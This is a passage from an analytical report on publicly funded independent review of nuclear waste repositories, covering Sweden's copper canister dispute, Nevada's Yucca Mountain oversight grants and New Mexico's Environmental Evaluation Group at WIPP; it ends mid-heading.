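SKB's application ran to about 9,000 pages. The Land and Environment Court, part of Nacka District Court, heard the case over five weeks in September and October 2017, with three weeks in the Stockholm area and one in each of the two municipalities. According to Goldstick, all the environmental groups that took part opposed the application, and so did the independent scientists who made submissions. Oskarshamn supported it, and Östhammar declined to take a position.

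In its opinion of 23 January 2018, Nacka District Court (2018) told the government that the repository was permissible only if SKB showed that it would be safe despite uncertainty about five processes:

- general corrosion in oxygen-free water;
- pitting, in which sulphide eats small holes into the metal instead of thinning it evenly;
- stress corrosion cracking, in which sulphide and a pull on the metal together open up cracks;
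- hydrogen embrittlement, in which hydrogen enters the copper and weakens it;
- the effect of radiation on pitting, cracking and embrittlement.

The court wanted SKB to consider the "sauna effect" in connection with pitting and cracking. Spent fuel gives off heat, so groundwater that seeps into the hole where a canister is placed may evaporate and leave its salts behind, making the remaining water more corrosive.

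To reach this opinion, the court first collected the uncertainties raised anywhere in the case, including in the opponents' written submissions and testimony. It then compared them with those in SKB's safety analysis and asked whether any that SKB had left out were large enough to put compliance with the legal risk limit in doubt. SKB had calculated a risk well below the limit, which left some room for error. On this basis, the court accepted the remaining doubts about the clay and the rock, but not those about the canister. It also refused to consider research that SKB would do after the decision.

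SSM told the government on the same day that it could approve the application. MKG's *The Swedish Environmental Court's no to the final repository* quotes SSM's reason, that SKB had the "potential to achieve" the safety requirements. Like the court, SSM wanted more information about pitting, cracking and embrittlement, but it would accept this information at the next stage of licensing, whereas the court wanted it before the government decided. The two bodies therefore disagreed less about copper than about how much an applicant must prove before approval.

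MKG and the Society for Nature Conservation called the opinion a victory for the environmental movement and for science. It was a victory on the canister, but the groups had also wanted SKB to investigate other methods, especially very deep boreholes, and the court found SKB's account of the alternatives sufficient. The court also approved of Forsmark as a location, which several researchers had criticised.

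The grants probably helped the objections to the canister reach the court in an organised form, but the court might have heard them anyway. The grants paid the salaries of the staff who presented the canister's weaknesses for MKG and the Society for Nature Conservation during the proceedings, and the court says that it weighed what the opposing parties submitted. But scientists also made submissions of their own. MKG's *Translation into English of the Swedish Environmental Court's opinion* adds that SSM's main corrosion expert had not wanted to say yes at that point, and that this may have influenced the court.

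The opinion had an immediate local effect. Östhammar had planned a referendum on the repository for 4 March 2018 and cancelled it within hours.

### SKB's reply and the experts' reviews

SKB stepped up its work on the five processes and sent the government a supplementary report in 2019. SSM asked the two pairs of experts to review this report. Szakálos and Leygraf concluded that SKB had not dealt satisfactorily with any of the five processes. Scully and Hicks were much more favourable but did not consider every issue resolved.

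| The court's concern | Scully and Hicks | Szakálos and Leygraf |
|---|---|---|
| Corrosion in oxygen-free water | Research has exhausted the plausible scenarios | Could penetrate a canister within a few hundred years |
| Pitting | Little evidence for the usual mechanism, but shallow pits remain unexplained | Occurred in three projects, so it will occur in the repository |
| Stress corrosion cracking | Short tests cannot rule out very slow cracks | Will contribute to early failures |
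| Hydrogen embrittlement | The classical form is no concern, but a slow form needs study | Will cause most early failures |
| Radiation | The dose rate appears too low to matter much | SKB has not studied the combined effects in groundwater |

The two reviews differ greatly on the sauna effect. Each canister gives off about 1,700 watts. Szakálos and Leygraf expected nearly 100 °C at the canister's surface and about 12 °C in the tunnel above, so vapour would rise out of the hole and condense in the tunnel. Clay swells and closes such escape routes once it has soaked up enough water. But the rock at Forsmark is unusually dry, and they thought the clay could take several thousand years to soak up that much.

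Scully and Hicks found SKB's answer reasonable. In SKB's account, the vapour condenses in the cooler clay close to the canister, so only a limited amount of water, carrying a limited amount of salt, can enter the hole before the clay is full. Scully and Hicks still wanted a better explanation of why chloride had built up near the heater in FEBEX, an 18-year test in Switzerland. They also noted that SKB had made its argument for chloride but not for sulphide.

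Their more important criticism concerned slow cracks. Most researchers had looked for cracking by slowly stretching a copper bar in a sulphide solution until it broke. Two of the five studies that Scully and Hicks discuss showed signs of cracks, often shorter than a single grain of copper, about 0.05 millimetres. The copper in these tests received about 10,000 times as much sulphide as SKB expects in most of the repository. SKB therefore considered cracking unlikely.

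Scully and Hicks agreed that any crack in the repository would grow extremely slowly, but they thought this made the method a poor one, because the bar snaps within days while a dangerous crack might need decades or centuries to develop. They recommended using already cracked copper and measuring over a long time whether the crack grows.

Szakálos and Leygraf expected up to 2,400 of SKB's roughly 6,000 planned canisters (40 per cent) to fail within 100 to 200 years, mostly through embrittlement. They said that SKB's safety analysis could not serve as a basis for the government's decision. These conclusions are extreme, and they rest partly on a reading of the copper hydroxide evidence that the replications had undermined.

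The point about slow cracks is more credible because Scully and Hicks rejected the critics' best-known claim and had nothing to gain by supporting another. It was also specific enough for SKB to act on. However, SSM paid both pairs of reviewers, and neither pair worked for the environmental groups. This shows that a regulator can choose to commission dissenting reviews itself. The groups did help to obtain the court opinion that prompted this round of reviews.

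### Twenty years in clay at Äspö

Laboratory tests leave out much of what happens in a real repository, so both sides paid close attention to the long term test of buffer material (LOT), a field test at Äspö. According to SSM's *Quality Assurance Review of the Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company's LOT Experiment* (2021), SKB buried several packages in the rock, each with a heated copper tube inside a column of bentonite clay. It also placed small copper samples in the clay.

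When SKB dug up a five-year test package in 2006, it found "unexpectedly high corrosion", according to MKG's account. SKB generally attributes corrosion in such field tests to oxygen from the air. MKG replied that copper and clay use up the oxygen within weeks or months, so something else must have kept the corrosion going.

A single package cannot easily settle this, because it shows how much copper has corroded but not when. A 20-year package should look much like a five-year one if trapped oxygen did all the damage at the start, but it should have lost about four times as much copper if corrosion continued at a steady rate. Differences in temperature and trapped air would make the comparison less precise but still informative. MKG had long asked SKB to dig up another package, and SKB had refused.

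SKB recovered two packages in 2019, after 20 years, and published its analysis in the autumn of 2020. The timing alone does not prove that MKG or the court brought this about. SSM then had Hicks, Baldwin and Scully check the quality of SKB's analysis (*Review Assignment for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority*, 2021). Two of the three had also reviewed SKB's report in 2019.

MKG had made three submissions to SSM's review by the end of 2020 and made another, *Fourth input to the SSM quality assurance review* (2021), on 5 March, in the period when the state budget paid for its work. The KTH researchers objected to how SSM had framed the task. In *Comments to the quality assurance review draft report*, Szakálos and Leygraf (2021) complained that SSM had not asked the reviewers to identify scientifically important work that was missing from the study. The objection is fair, because a quality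 review can establish that SKB measured carefully and reported its measurements honestly without establishing that it measured enough.

The two sides still disagreed after the field test. According to MKG's *News and events*, SSM told the government on 11 March 2021 that it accepted how SKB had analysed and presented the results. The final version of the quality review is dated 16 March, but SSM had a draft by February.

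The tests at Äspö also provided evidence on the sauna effect. In LOT, the chloride had spread fairly evenly through the clay, with no sign of salt build-up near the copper. Samples from SKB's Prototype Repository, a full-scale trial in the same laboratory, showed no build-up either. This supports SKB, but Scully and Hicks noted that the sampled clay was, or probably was, already soaked. Evaporation would have stopped by then, and any salt could have spread out again. The Äspö results are therefore weak evidence for what would happen during the long dry period expected at Forsmark.

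### From approval to construction

The government approved the repository on 27 January 2022, four years after the court's opinion. By then it had received SKB's supplementary report, SSM's view of it and the objections from KTH and the groups. In April the Society for Nature Conservation, two of its local branches, Friends of the Earth, Nature and Youth Sweden and MKG asked for a judicial review, according to MKG's *The Supreme Administrative Court confirms the government's decision on the repository*. They added new material twice, the second time on 8 May 2023. Three days later the Supreme Administrative Court (2023) upheld the government's decision. MKG had warned in 2018 that an approval might not survive such a review unless the government first examined the canister thoroughly.

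The case then went back to the Land and Environment Court for a permit with detailed conditions. On 24 October 2024, the court (Nacka tingsrätt, 2024) gave SKB permission to build and operate the repository and the plant that will fill the canisters. The plant may handle up to 200 canisters a year. *Mark- och miljödomstolen ger tillstånd till ett slutförvar för använt kärnbränsle* (Nacka tingsrätt, 2024) confirms that the state alone is responsible for environmental damage after closure, the subject of the court's other main condition in 2018.

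In a separate judgment that day, Nacka tingsrätt (2024) rejected most of the appeals that MKG, Milkas and others had brought against a 2013 decision to grant exemptions from the rules on protected species.

According to SKB, the permit came with an order that let the company begin work on the site at the turn of the year. The order allowed work to go ahead despite MKG's appeal against the permit, and SKB started in January 2025. SSM's stepwise review of the safety reports continued separately.

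The copper dispute therefore did not stop the repository or change its canister, but it contributed to a delay of some years and led SKB to do more experiments and give the government more evidence. It also led two reviewers whom SSM trusted to define a test for slow cracking that SKB had not yet done. These results look respectable for at most SEK 3.5 million a year, although they will seem meagre both to people who hoped that funded critics would defeat a bad design and to people who think the design was sound all along.

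### The same canister in Finland

Finland's Onkalo repository, in the municipality of Eurajoki, uses the same method and received its operating licence in October 2026. The authorities in both countries have thus accepted a copper canister in clay and crystalline rock.

Finnish research featured on both sides of the Swedish argument. In a project at the research centre VTT, scientists exposed copper to artificial groundwater containing sulphide-producing microbes and found pits at only 12 °C. Szakálos and Leygraf used this finding as evidence against SKB. A group around Digby Macdonald argued that the sulphide layer on copper can protect the metal and then break down in places, which is how pits usually begin. Another group, around David Shoesmith, disputed this, and Scully and Hicks considered the cause of the shallow pits unresolved. Scully and Hicks also list a 2003 report by Posiva, the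 Finnish implementer, among the works supporting faster corrosion in oxygen-free water.

None of this required a grant to an environmental group, so scientists and even an implementer can reveal awkward results by themselves. Sweden differed in that a court examined the evidence with the opponents present. Goldstick, writing in 2019, knew of no other country where a court had reviewed an application for a spent fuel system.

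It is unclear whether Eurajoki or any Finnish environmental group had public money for its own review, so Finland is not a clean example of what happens without such funding. MKG's *News and events* mentions a statement that the Swedish critics sent to the Finnish government about Posiva's application for Onkalo's operating licence. Under SSM's terms for 2022, Swedish grant money could not pay for opinions on other countries' repositories.

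### The end of the grants

In July 2022 the environment ministry (Miljödepartementet) proposed letting environmental groups draw on the Nuclear Waste Fund again. The money would have covered their work on SSM's stepwise review and on the yearly local consultations with SKB. Sweden's government changed after the election that autumn. The November 2023 bill kept the new funding for municipalities but dropped the funding for environmental groups.

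The Swedish government reasoned that it had now settled where the repository would go and that the process had entered a more technical phase. It said the municipalities would have money to follow that phase and inform the public, so people could get much of their insight through them. Environmental groups could still apply for general grants from the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency. SKB and two nuclear power companies, Vattenfall and Sydkraft Nuclear Power, had also argued that the groups had no designated role in what came next and that the industry should not have to pay for them.

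The groups had argued for continued funding a year earlier, in their October 2022 comments on the ministry's proposal. They said the expertise they had built up over 17 years could quickly disappear. The government had stressed the need for continued research when it approved the repository, and the groups said MKG could follow that research and raise important questions in SSM's review. They also pointed out that the Swedish Council for Nuclear Waste, which advises the government, was about to close. That council, several county boards and both municipalities supported the ministry's proposal or had no objection to it. SSM wanted the state to clarify the groups' role before restoring the grants.

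The argument about a more technical phase can equally support the opposite conclusion, because the questions left open in 2019, about slow cracks and shallow pits, are technical, and SSM has to judge the answers during the stepwise review. The municipalities are also not an obvious replacement for the groups. They may be better at informing residents, but at the 2017 hearing the groups and the scientists challenged the canister, while the future host municipality took no position.

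Cost is not a convincing reason either. If all the groups together had received the maximum of SEK 3.5 million in each of the roughly 70 years from construction to closure, their share of the project's estimated cost would have been:

(3.5 million × 70) ÷ 150,000 million ≈ 0.0016, or about 0.16 per cent.

The government could have made a better case for ending the grants. Environmental groups answer only to their members, unlike councils, which answer to all their voters, and paid critics have little reason to drop an objection when the evidence contradicts it. With permanent funding, groups might have kept repeating the claim about oxygen-free water long after researchers had failed to reproduce the result. That could also be a reason to keep the grants but attach conditions, such as requiring groups to submit their technical claims to outside experts.

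MKG learned in February 2023 that it would get nothing from the state budget for 2024. It spent its reduced 2023 grant on scaled-down work and on closing its office, and its last employee, the director Johan Swahn, left on 31 December 2023. MKG blamed the government, which it said had little interest in civil society. It also wrote that only the nuclear industry had opposed further money, but SSM had reservations and an organisation called Kvalitativ kärnavfallsinformation had also objected.

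MKG still exists, and its volunteer board is especially interested in how to warn future generations about the waste. Milkas is also still active and submitted comments to the authorities in 2025.

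## Nevada: state and county oversight of Yucca Mountain

The United States began paying for outside scrutiny of its repository plans in 1983, twelve years before Sweden, and spent much more than Sweden did. The money went to the state of Nevada, and later also to ten counties, to examine the Department of Energy's plans for Yucca Mountain, northwest of Las Vegas. Nevada's government opposed the repository throughout. Nye County, which contains the mountain, drilled its own boreholes and concluded that the repository could probably be safe.

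### What the law paid for

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the Department of Energy (DOE) responsible for carrying out the nuclear waste program and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responsible for regulating it. Congress considered state and public participation essential to public confidence, according to *DOE Needs to Ensure Nevada's Conformance With Grant Requirements* (1990), a report by GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress. The Act therefore required DOE to make grants to affected states and tribes.

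DOE first picked three sites for detailed study, in Washington State, Texas and Nevada. In 1987 Congress amended the law to limit the study to Yucca Mountain. The amendments also ended grants to states other than Nevada and made local governments eligible for them. Nye County qualified automatically as the host, and DOE could add neighbouring counties. DOE eventually recognised eight more counties in Nevada and one in California, although two of them, Esmeralda and Inyo, had to go to court first. Inyo County's *Affected Units of Local Government* lists one eligible tribe, the Timbisha Shoshone.

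The state and counties could use the grants to:

- review DOE's work for effects on the economy, health, safety and the environment;
- prepare a request for help with those effects;
- monitor, test or evaluate DOE's investigation of the site;
- inform Nevada residents;
- question DOE and send it comments and recommendations.

Nevada's right to carry out tests went well beyond Sweden's payments to municipalities, which were mainly for information and assessment. Testing also mattered for Nevada's veto. If the President recommended the site, the state could send Congress a notice of disapproval with its reasons, and the project could then go ahead only if both houses voted to override it. In its guidelines, DOE tried to keep the state's own testing to a minimum, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1985 that this was unlawful because Nevada might need tests to give informed reasons. The tests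 still had to be scientifically justifiable and done by competent contractors, and they could not unreasonably delay DOE.

Nevada used its veto in April 2002, and Congress overrode it that July. The counties had no veto at all.

The Act did not let grants cover salaries and travel that a government would have paid for anyway. Congress later added limits through its yearly spending laws. From 1989 it banned using the money to influence legislation, and by fiscal year 1992 it had also banned using it for litigation. In 1993 it ruled out multistate campaigns and other coalition building that broke its restrictions, and said that Nevada could use the money only for oversight. For 1994 and 1995 it narrowed this to "scientific" oversight.

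### How much money, and when it stopped

As in Sweden, the money came from a waste fund that the nuclear industry paid into, but DOE could spend it only as Congress allowed each year, and the amounts changed abruptly.

| Period | Recipient | Federal oversight money |
|---|---|---|
| March 1983 to April 1986 | Nevada | $2.9 million |
| May 1986 to February 1987 | Nevada | $4.4 million |
| March 1987 to June 1988 | Nevada | $14.0 million |
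| July 1988 to June 1989 | Nevada | $11.0 million |
| Fiscal year 1990 | Nevada | $5 million, plus up to $6 million at DOE's discretion |
| Fiscal years 1991 to 1995 | Nevada | About $25 million in total |
| Fiscal year 1996 | Nevada and the counties | None |
| Fiscal years 2001 and 2002 | Ten local governments | $12 million in total |
| Fiscal year 2004 | The counties | $4 million |

Nevada asked for $23.1 million for the year beginning July 1988 and received less than half. Congress was worried about the rising cost and about how the state was using the money. GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (1989) found that DOE had not evaluated how much Nevada needed when it budgeted for the grants.

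Congress restored the counties' funding for fiscal year 1998. For several years it gave them a total of $6 million a year, including about $2 million for Nye County, then cut the total to $4 million in 2004. The smaller counties could not do much science with their shares. Churchill County said it could not afford independent scientific work, and it shared with Lander County a consultant who attended meetings and read reports.

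Nevada could afford specialists and hired them mostly as separate contractors, whereas New Mexico had a permanent review group for its own repository. In the year to June 1989, Nevada had 80 contracts with 69 contractors. GAO's *Nevada's Use of Nuclear Waste Grant Funds* (1996) reports that the state spent $5.4 million in fiscal year 1995, including about $2.3 million (42 per cent) on scientific contractors. The largest contracts included $500,000 to study groundwater hazards and about $411,000 to study faults and earthquakes. Another $158,000 paid for research on volcanic risk. Nevada also paid ten outside experts to review its socioeconomic studies.

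DOE was responsible for both developing the repository and distributing the money for its oversight. The director of Nevada's nuclear agency told GAO that DOE had used its control of the grants to limit and influence the state's oversight. Partly to ease this conflict, Congress had DOE pay the money directly starting in fiscal year 1992, and Nevada then certified each year that it had spent the money lawfully.

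### Nye County's boreholes

Nye is a large, thinly populated county that already contained the federal government's main nuclear weapons test site. The county began monitoring DOE's search for a repository in 1983 and opened a nuclear waste office in 1987. The Act entitled the county to its own representative at the site. *Nye County Nevada's Oversight Role in the Department of Energy's Yucca Mountain* (Bradshaw and Murphy, 2004) dates this post from 1992, the year of the county's agreement with DOE, but the Nye County Nuclear Waste Repository Project Office says the county hired a full-time representative in 1993.

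The first holder was Nick Stellavato, whose experience included geology, hydrology and drilling. He put together a team of outside specialists for the county's Independent Scientific Investigations Program. A July 1994 agreement gave the county access to run its own tests, and fieldwork began that December.

#### Air inside the mountain

DOE planned to put the waste in rock above the water table, where the movement of air affects how warm and wet the repository becomes. Nye County completed a borehole called ONC#1 in March 1995 and put instruments in one of DOE's boreholes, NRG-4. In August it fitted temperature, pressure and humidity sensors to DOE's tunnel boring machine.

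A layer of porous volcanic rock lies above the planned repository and can damp the changes in air pressure that weather causes at the surface. In mid-June 1995, the boring machine broke through this layer while seven probes in NRG-4 were recording the pressure. This let the county test whether the layer had been holding back the air. If it had, pressure deeper down should have followed the weather more closely once air could also enter through the tunnel.

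Nye County Nuclear Waste Repository Project Office's *Independent Scientific Investigations Program Final Report, Fiscal Years 1996–2001* (2001) describes the computer model that the county's scientists built next. They simulated air flowing through a tunnel and compared the results with the temperature and humidity measured during construction. One simulation covered 1,000 years and assumed that 4 millimetres of water a year entered the mountain. In the model, ventilation dried and cooled the rock.

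The county used this work to propose alternative repository designs. In fiscal year 1998, the NRC and the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, which Congress had set up to oversee DOE, invited county representatives to present the designs, according to Affected Units of Local Government's *Yucca Mountain Project Program Summaries*. It is unclear whether the proposals led DOE to change its own design.

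#### Water below the mountain

The county's drilling had a clearer effect. Groundwater from under Yucca Mountain flows towards Amargosa Valley, the nearest population centre, passing through alluvium (loose sediment laid down by streams). Some radionuclides stick to sediment, so the alluvium could delay them. DOE's safety case relied heavily on delay in the groundwater, but DOE had drilled too little in the alluvium to know how it behaved.

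Nye County started its Early Warning Drilling Program in 1998 to fill this gap and to leave behind wells that could warn residents of contamination. It drilled 39 holes in four phases (10, 15, 9 and 5). It also began work with the US Geological Survey on a group of wells for testing the alluvium.

In one test there, scientists pumped water from a well called 19D and measured how the water level fell. If water can reach a well equally easily from all sides, the level falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the pumping time. If barriers on two sides confine the flow to a strip, the fall eventually follows the square root of time:

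- flow from all sides: fall in water level ∝ log *t*
- flow along a strip: fall in water level ∝ √*t*

Late in the test, the response at 19D matched the second pattern, which suggests that faults or less permeable sediment divide the ground into compartments. This matters for safety because water confined to a strip touches less sediment, so radionuclides have less to stick to. The scientists also injected tracers into the well and measured how much they recovered by pumping.

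DOE used the results of the drilling. NRC (2001) called the alluvium an important but inadequately characterised part of the groundwater path, and named the county's programme as DOE's primary source of data on it. The county says DOE later used its information in the licence application. This is probably the best result any funded body in Nevada or Sweden has achieved, because a host community gave DOE measurements it needed and did not have.

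It helped that the county followed the nuclear industry's quality rules. The NRC accepted its quality programme in March 1999, and the county published its data and gave DOE parts of some samples. DOE still checked the measurements. The *Data Qualification Report* describes a comparison of the county's water levels with those of the US Geological Survey, to decide whether the project could treat the county's data as "qualified".

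The programme was less independent of DOE than its name implies. DOE paid for the fieldwork through grants separate from the oversight money from Congress, and the county needed DOE's permission to work at the site. After Congress approved Yucca Mountain in 2002, DOE held that the site investigation was over and that it no longer had to fund the county's testing. The county had planned up to 30 more boreholes for its fifth phase but had to scale back the plan drastically.

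### Two recipients, two conclusions

DOE applied for a licence in 2008. The NRC lets other parties file contentions, which are specific objections for a licensing board to hear. According to a timeline by the Nevada Legislature, the NRC admitted 299 contentions from 18 parties in 2009.

Lacy, Voegele and Jaszczak (2012), in *Nye County Nevada Perspectives on the State of the Yucca Mountain Project*, say that Nevada filed over 200 contentions and demanded that the NRC reject the application. The board admitted six contentions from Nye County, each with a simple and inexpensive remedy. The county expected the repository to protect its residents adequately if the NRC added suitable conditions to the construction permit. Lacy directed the county's nuclear waste office and the other two were its consultants, so the comparison favours Nye.

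The same Act funded both a determined opponent of Yucca Mountain and a county that came to support completing the licensing process. This contradicts, as a general rule, the suspicion of some critics that funded review produces opposition because experts who find no problems may not get another contract. It also contradicts the suspicion of others that funded review buys consent.

But each recipient's position ended up close to its interests. Nevada had opposed the site since the 1980s, and opposition was popular in statewide elections. Nye County was officially neutral, but it hoped for economic development and received money in place of the taxes it could have charged an ordinary business. Its political support also went further than its scientific conclusion, which was that there was "no reason to believe" that the repository could not be safe. This is weaker than showing that it would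 be safe.

In other counties too, funding seems to have made governments better at pursuing what they already wanted. Clark County, which includes Las Vegas and depends on tourism, used oversight money to argue against the project in Washington. Lincoln County hired consultants to "maximize benefits" from the project. In 1995 officials in Lincoln County and the city of Caliente asked for a temporary waste storage site there, and Nevada sued to remove them from office.

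This makes the recipient's conclusion a poor measure of a review's quality. A better measure is whether the other side can use the work, and Nye County's boreholes do well by that measure. Nevada's contentions are harder to judge because the project stopped before a licensing board could hear them in full. The number of contentions is weak evidence of their merit, since a state that wants to stop a project has reason to raise every objection it can. It is also unclear how many drew on studies funded by federal grants.

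### The audits and Nevada's reply

GAO concluded in 1990 that Nevada had improperly spent up to $1.05 million of the $32.3 million it had received by June 1989, or about 3 per cent. Up to $608,000 had gone to two law firms registered as lobbyists and up to $75,000 to suing DOE. The state had also exceeded a spending limit on socioeconomic studies and used one year's grant to pay the previous year's bills. GAO found that the state had spent most of the money properly, largely on independent studies and technical reviews.

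The dispute over lobbying began in 1987, when DOE added a clause to the grant agreement banning the use of grants to influence federal legislation. Nevada deleted the clause and sent the agreement back, and DOE released the money anyway. The director of the state's agency told the auditors that the Act required Nevada to deal with Congress, that members of Congress had made the first contact, and that answering their questions was not lobbying. However, the director had written in October 1987 that one firm's activities were "clearly in the area of lobbying". DOE later accepted the state's explanation for that firm, which had received $395,000.

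Nevada argued in court that the Act gave DOE no power to forbid the state from spending grant money on litigation. The appeals court ruled against the state in September 1987. Nevada then said that the ruling did not apply to earlier spending, but GAO disagreed, and DOE deducted about $75,000 from the state's grant for fiscal year 1993. The state seems to have learned from this, as GAO found no misuse of grants for litigation when it reviewed them again in 1996. Nevada's outside lawyer billed separately for court work, and the state paid for it with its own money.

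The 1996 audit mainly concerned publicity. GAO objected to activities under two contracts that together cost $697,000. A San Francisco public relations firm had tried to interest national newspapers in Nevada's case and produced a 16-minute video for schools in which pupils rejected the repository and urged viewers to write to Congress. GAO considered the video an attempt to influence legislation. Nevada replied that residents get their information from national sources, that DOE's own educational material was one-sided, and that every cost GAO had questioned was allowable. GAO pointed out that the state could campaign with its own money.

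The counties fared worse. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Oversight Funds Provided to Local Governments in the State of Nevada* (2003) questioned $3.3 million, or 46 per cent, of the $7.2 million that Clark, Lincoln and Nye counties had spent over two years. Clark County had given an award to a student who collected signatures against the repository, and Lincoln County had paid for a hospital improvement plan. But the auditors questioned the full amount of some invoices because they were too vague to separate proper charges from improper ones, so the proportion misspent may have been lower.

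Two years later, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Use of Oversight Funds by the State of Nevada and Affected Units* (2005) questioned another $1.2 million that Nevada and the same three counties had spent. Nye County, which had the best scientific record of the counties, had used nearly $485,000 on economic development and other unrelated work.

Someone has to check how public money is spent, and the recipients were at fault for the vague invoices and missing records. But DOE was an awkward choice to do the checking, because strict control would have looked like an attempt to silence critics, and auditors criticized it when its control was lax. In 1996, DOE told GAO that another agency should do any further checking. Sweden's arrangement was somewhat better because SKB had no say in individual payments.

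The ban on litigation is harder to justify than the ban on publicity. A state may need lawyers to act on a flaw its scientists have found, particularly when DOE rejects their findings. But Congress had reason not to let a waste fund pay for lawsuits meant to stop the fund's own project. A narrower rule could have let the fund pay for presenting technical evidence at licensing hearings while leaving states to pay for their own lawsuits against DOE.

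### What remained after the project stopped

President Obama had promised to stop Yucca Mountain, and in 2010 his administration told DOE to withdraw the licence application. Congress provided no money for the project from fiscal year 2012. In 2013 a court ruled that the NRC had to resume its review, as The Nevada Independent reports, but four years later the NRC was still waiting for money from Congress before it could schedule hearings.

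Nye County had the most to lose from the shutdown. It was then receiving about $4 million a year for oversight and $9 million in place of taxes, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *State losing more jobs in Yucca shutdown*. The oversight money supported 13 employees and about a dozen contractors, and the county's director expected to move the employees to other posts or lay them off. The shutdown also threatened the county's groundwater monitoring, and the early warning wells can protect residents only if somebody keeps testing the water.

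Lincoln County received its last payment in early 2012. In a presentation to state legislators, the county counted 225 studies and reports since the 1980s and suggested that they would guide the updates needed if the project resumed. Such reports remain after staff leave, but a county without staff may struggle to use them.

Nevada paid to keep some of its expertise. For the two years from July 2017, legislative committees approved $3.8 million for the state's nuclear agency and about $3.4 million for the attorney general's nuclear waste litigation, according to RadWaste Monitor. A full licensing fight would need much more. The agency's head estimated that hearings would take at least four years and cost Nevada about $50 million, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The state's budget request for the years from 2025 still included five posts at the agency, whose duties include independent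 technical studies.

A community elsewhere that is considering a repository cannot count on similar support, because the Act reserves its oversight grants for Nevada and for local governments affected by Yucca Mountain. The Act does require DOE to offer any host of a repository site an on-site representative, with reasonable expenses paid from the waste fund. But Lacy and colleagues argue that DOE cannot pursue another site unless Congress changes the law.

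If Congress does so, it will also have to decide how long the funding should continue. The current Act ends oversight grants two years after a repository receives its licence to accept waste. Nye County wanted them to continue for as long as the repository exists.

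## New Mexico: a permanent review group for one repository

New Mexico also used federal money to examine a repository that DOE wanted to build in the state, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), 40 kilometres east of Carlsbad. Unlike Nevada, which spread its grants over dozens of contractors, New Mexico kept one team of scientists for 26 years. The Environmental Evaluation Group (EEG) worked only on WIPP. It persuaded DOE to move the planned waste rooms and helped stop DOE from using a transport container that did not meet federal rules. DOE paid all of EEG's costs, and the group closed in 2004 after DOE cut its funding.

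### The group and its rules

WIPP takes transuranic waste from nuclear weapons production: paper, rubber, metal, sludge and other material contaminated with plutonium and similar heavy elements. The waste is placed in rooms 655 metres down in a thick bed of salt. In *Resolution of Site Characterization Issues at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*, Chaturvedi and Neill (2000) explain that the repository relies mainly on its geology. Nearly all the waste is in ordinary steel drums or boxes, which should be crushed and corroded within a few years as the salt closes around them. Chaturvedi and Neill both worked for EEG, and Neill was its director for many years.

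Congress authorised WIPP in 1979 and exempted it from NRC regulation. The EPA certified the repository only in 1998, so for most of the design period EEG did work that regulators largely do elsewhere.

New Mexico set up the group within its health department in 1978, with money from DOE. A 1981 agreement required DOE to help the state obtain the resources for a "meaningful independent review" of WIPP's effects on public health and safety. Congress then moved the group to the New Mexico Institute of Mining and Technology through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1989, and renewed the arrangement in the acts for 1994 and 2000. Because of the move, the group was not part of the state's environment department when the department issued WIPP's hazardous waste permit in 1999.

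According to the Southwest Research and Information Center, which campaigns against expanding WIPP, DOE did not choose the group's staff or topics and had no right to approve its reports before publication. EEG gave its reports away and regularly reported to state legislative committees. The reports are numbered up to 90, but number 14 never appeared.

At the end of 2003, EEG had 17 employees in Albuquerque and Carlsbad, including health physicists, engineers, a radiochemical analyst and a librarian. It described itself as neither a proponent nor an opponent of WIPP. The EPA regarded EEG's evaluations as independent of both DOE and the EPA.

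### Brine under the site

In 1981 DOE declared that it had investigated the site adequately. EEG, which had held two meetings of geologists the year before, thought several questions were still open. New Mexico's attorney general had sued DOE, and the July 1981 settlement included EEG's recommendations. DOE agreed to write eleven reports on particular geological questions and carry out six further investigations.

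One of these was to deepen a borehole called WIPP-12, which DOE had drilled in 1978 to the bottom of the salt formation that holds the repository. On 22 November 1981 the drillers struck pressurised brine at a depth of about 3,016 feet (919 metres), according to the project's *Basic data report*. The brine flowed out at 22 litres a second, and more than 4.3 million litres escaped before the crew controlled the well. Scientists later estimated that the reservoir held 2.7 billion litres, of which up to 80 million could reach the surface without pumping.

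Under DOE's original layout, the nearest waste would have been less than 200 metres from this borehole. EEG recommended moving the waste rooms, and DOE swapped them with an area intended for experiments without waste. The repository is now about 2 kilometres south of WIPP-12.

The new location did not avoid the brine altogether. In 1983 the Department of Energy (DOE) wrote that two shafts and about 9,000 feet of tunnels had confirmed its expectations about the underground geology. EEG also expressed confidence in the site that year but asked for a geophysical survey of the brine. DOE's survey in 1987 clearly indicated brine under parts of the repository, about 250 metres below the waste. Neill and Chaturvedi, in *Twenty Years of Independent Scientific Oversight of WIPP*, still count the move as an achievement because the rock to the south is less disturbed. That is reasonable, but the move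 improved safety less than the distance from WIPP-12 suggests.

EEG also dropped an objection when the evidence contradicted it. The geologist Roger Anderson had argued that groundwater was dissolving the salt from below, and two boreholes north of the site had found rock layers lower than expected. At EEG's urging, DOE drilled there to 1,319 metres and found no sign of dissolution. The core suggested instead that the salt had flowed slowly under gravity. Anderson examined the core and agreed, and EEG then told DOE that deep dissolution did not threaten the repository.

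### Who might drill into the waste

The brine is most dangerous if someone drills into it through the repository. The land around WIPP contains oil, gas and potash, and a drilling crew unaware of the repository could pass through a waste room and into the brine below. Pressure could then push contaminated brine up towards an aquifer or the surface. EEG published its first calculations of the radiation doses this could cause in January 1982, two months after WIPP's drillers struck brine.

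The EPA's original standard told DOE to assume no more than 30 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years, based on drilling near the site in the 1970s. EEG published studies of the area's oil and gas leases in 1992 and its petroleum resources in 1994. In 1996 the EPA required DOE to calculate a new rate from the past hundred years of drilling in the region, which came to 46.8. For a repository of 50 hectares, or half a square kilometre, the two rates give:

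- old rate: 30 × 0.5 = 15 boreholes
- new rate: 46.8 × 0.5 = 23.4 boreholes

Most of these holes would miss the waste, because the 56 planned rooms cover only about a tenth of that area. DOE used the higher rate in its 1996 application, and the EPA certified WIPP two years later.

The EPA made this change, and it is unclear how much EEG's studies contributed. The new rate is only a convention, since it extends a century of drilling over 10,000 years. But under it, DOE had to test its safety case against more frequent drilling than the 1970s figure implied.

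### A container with one wall too few

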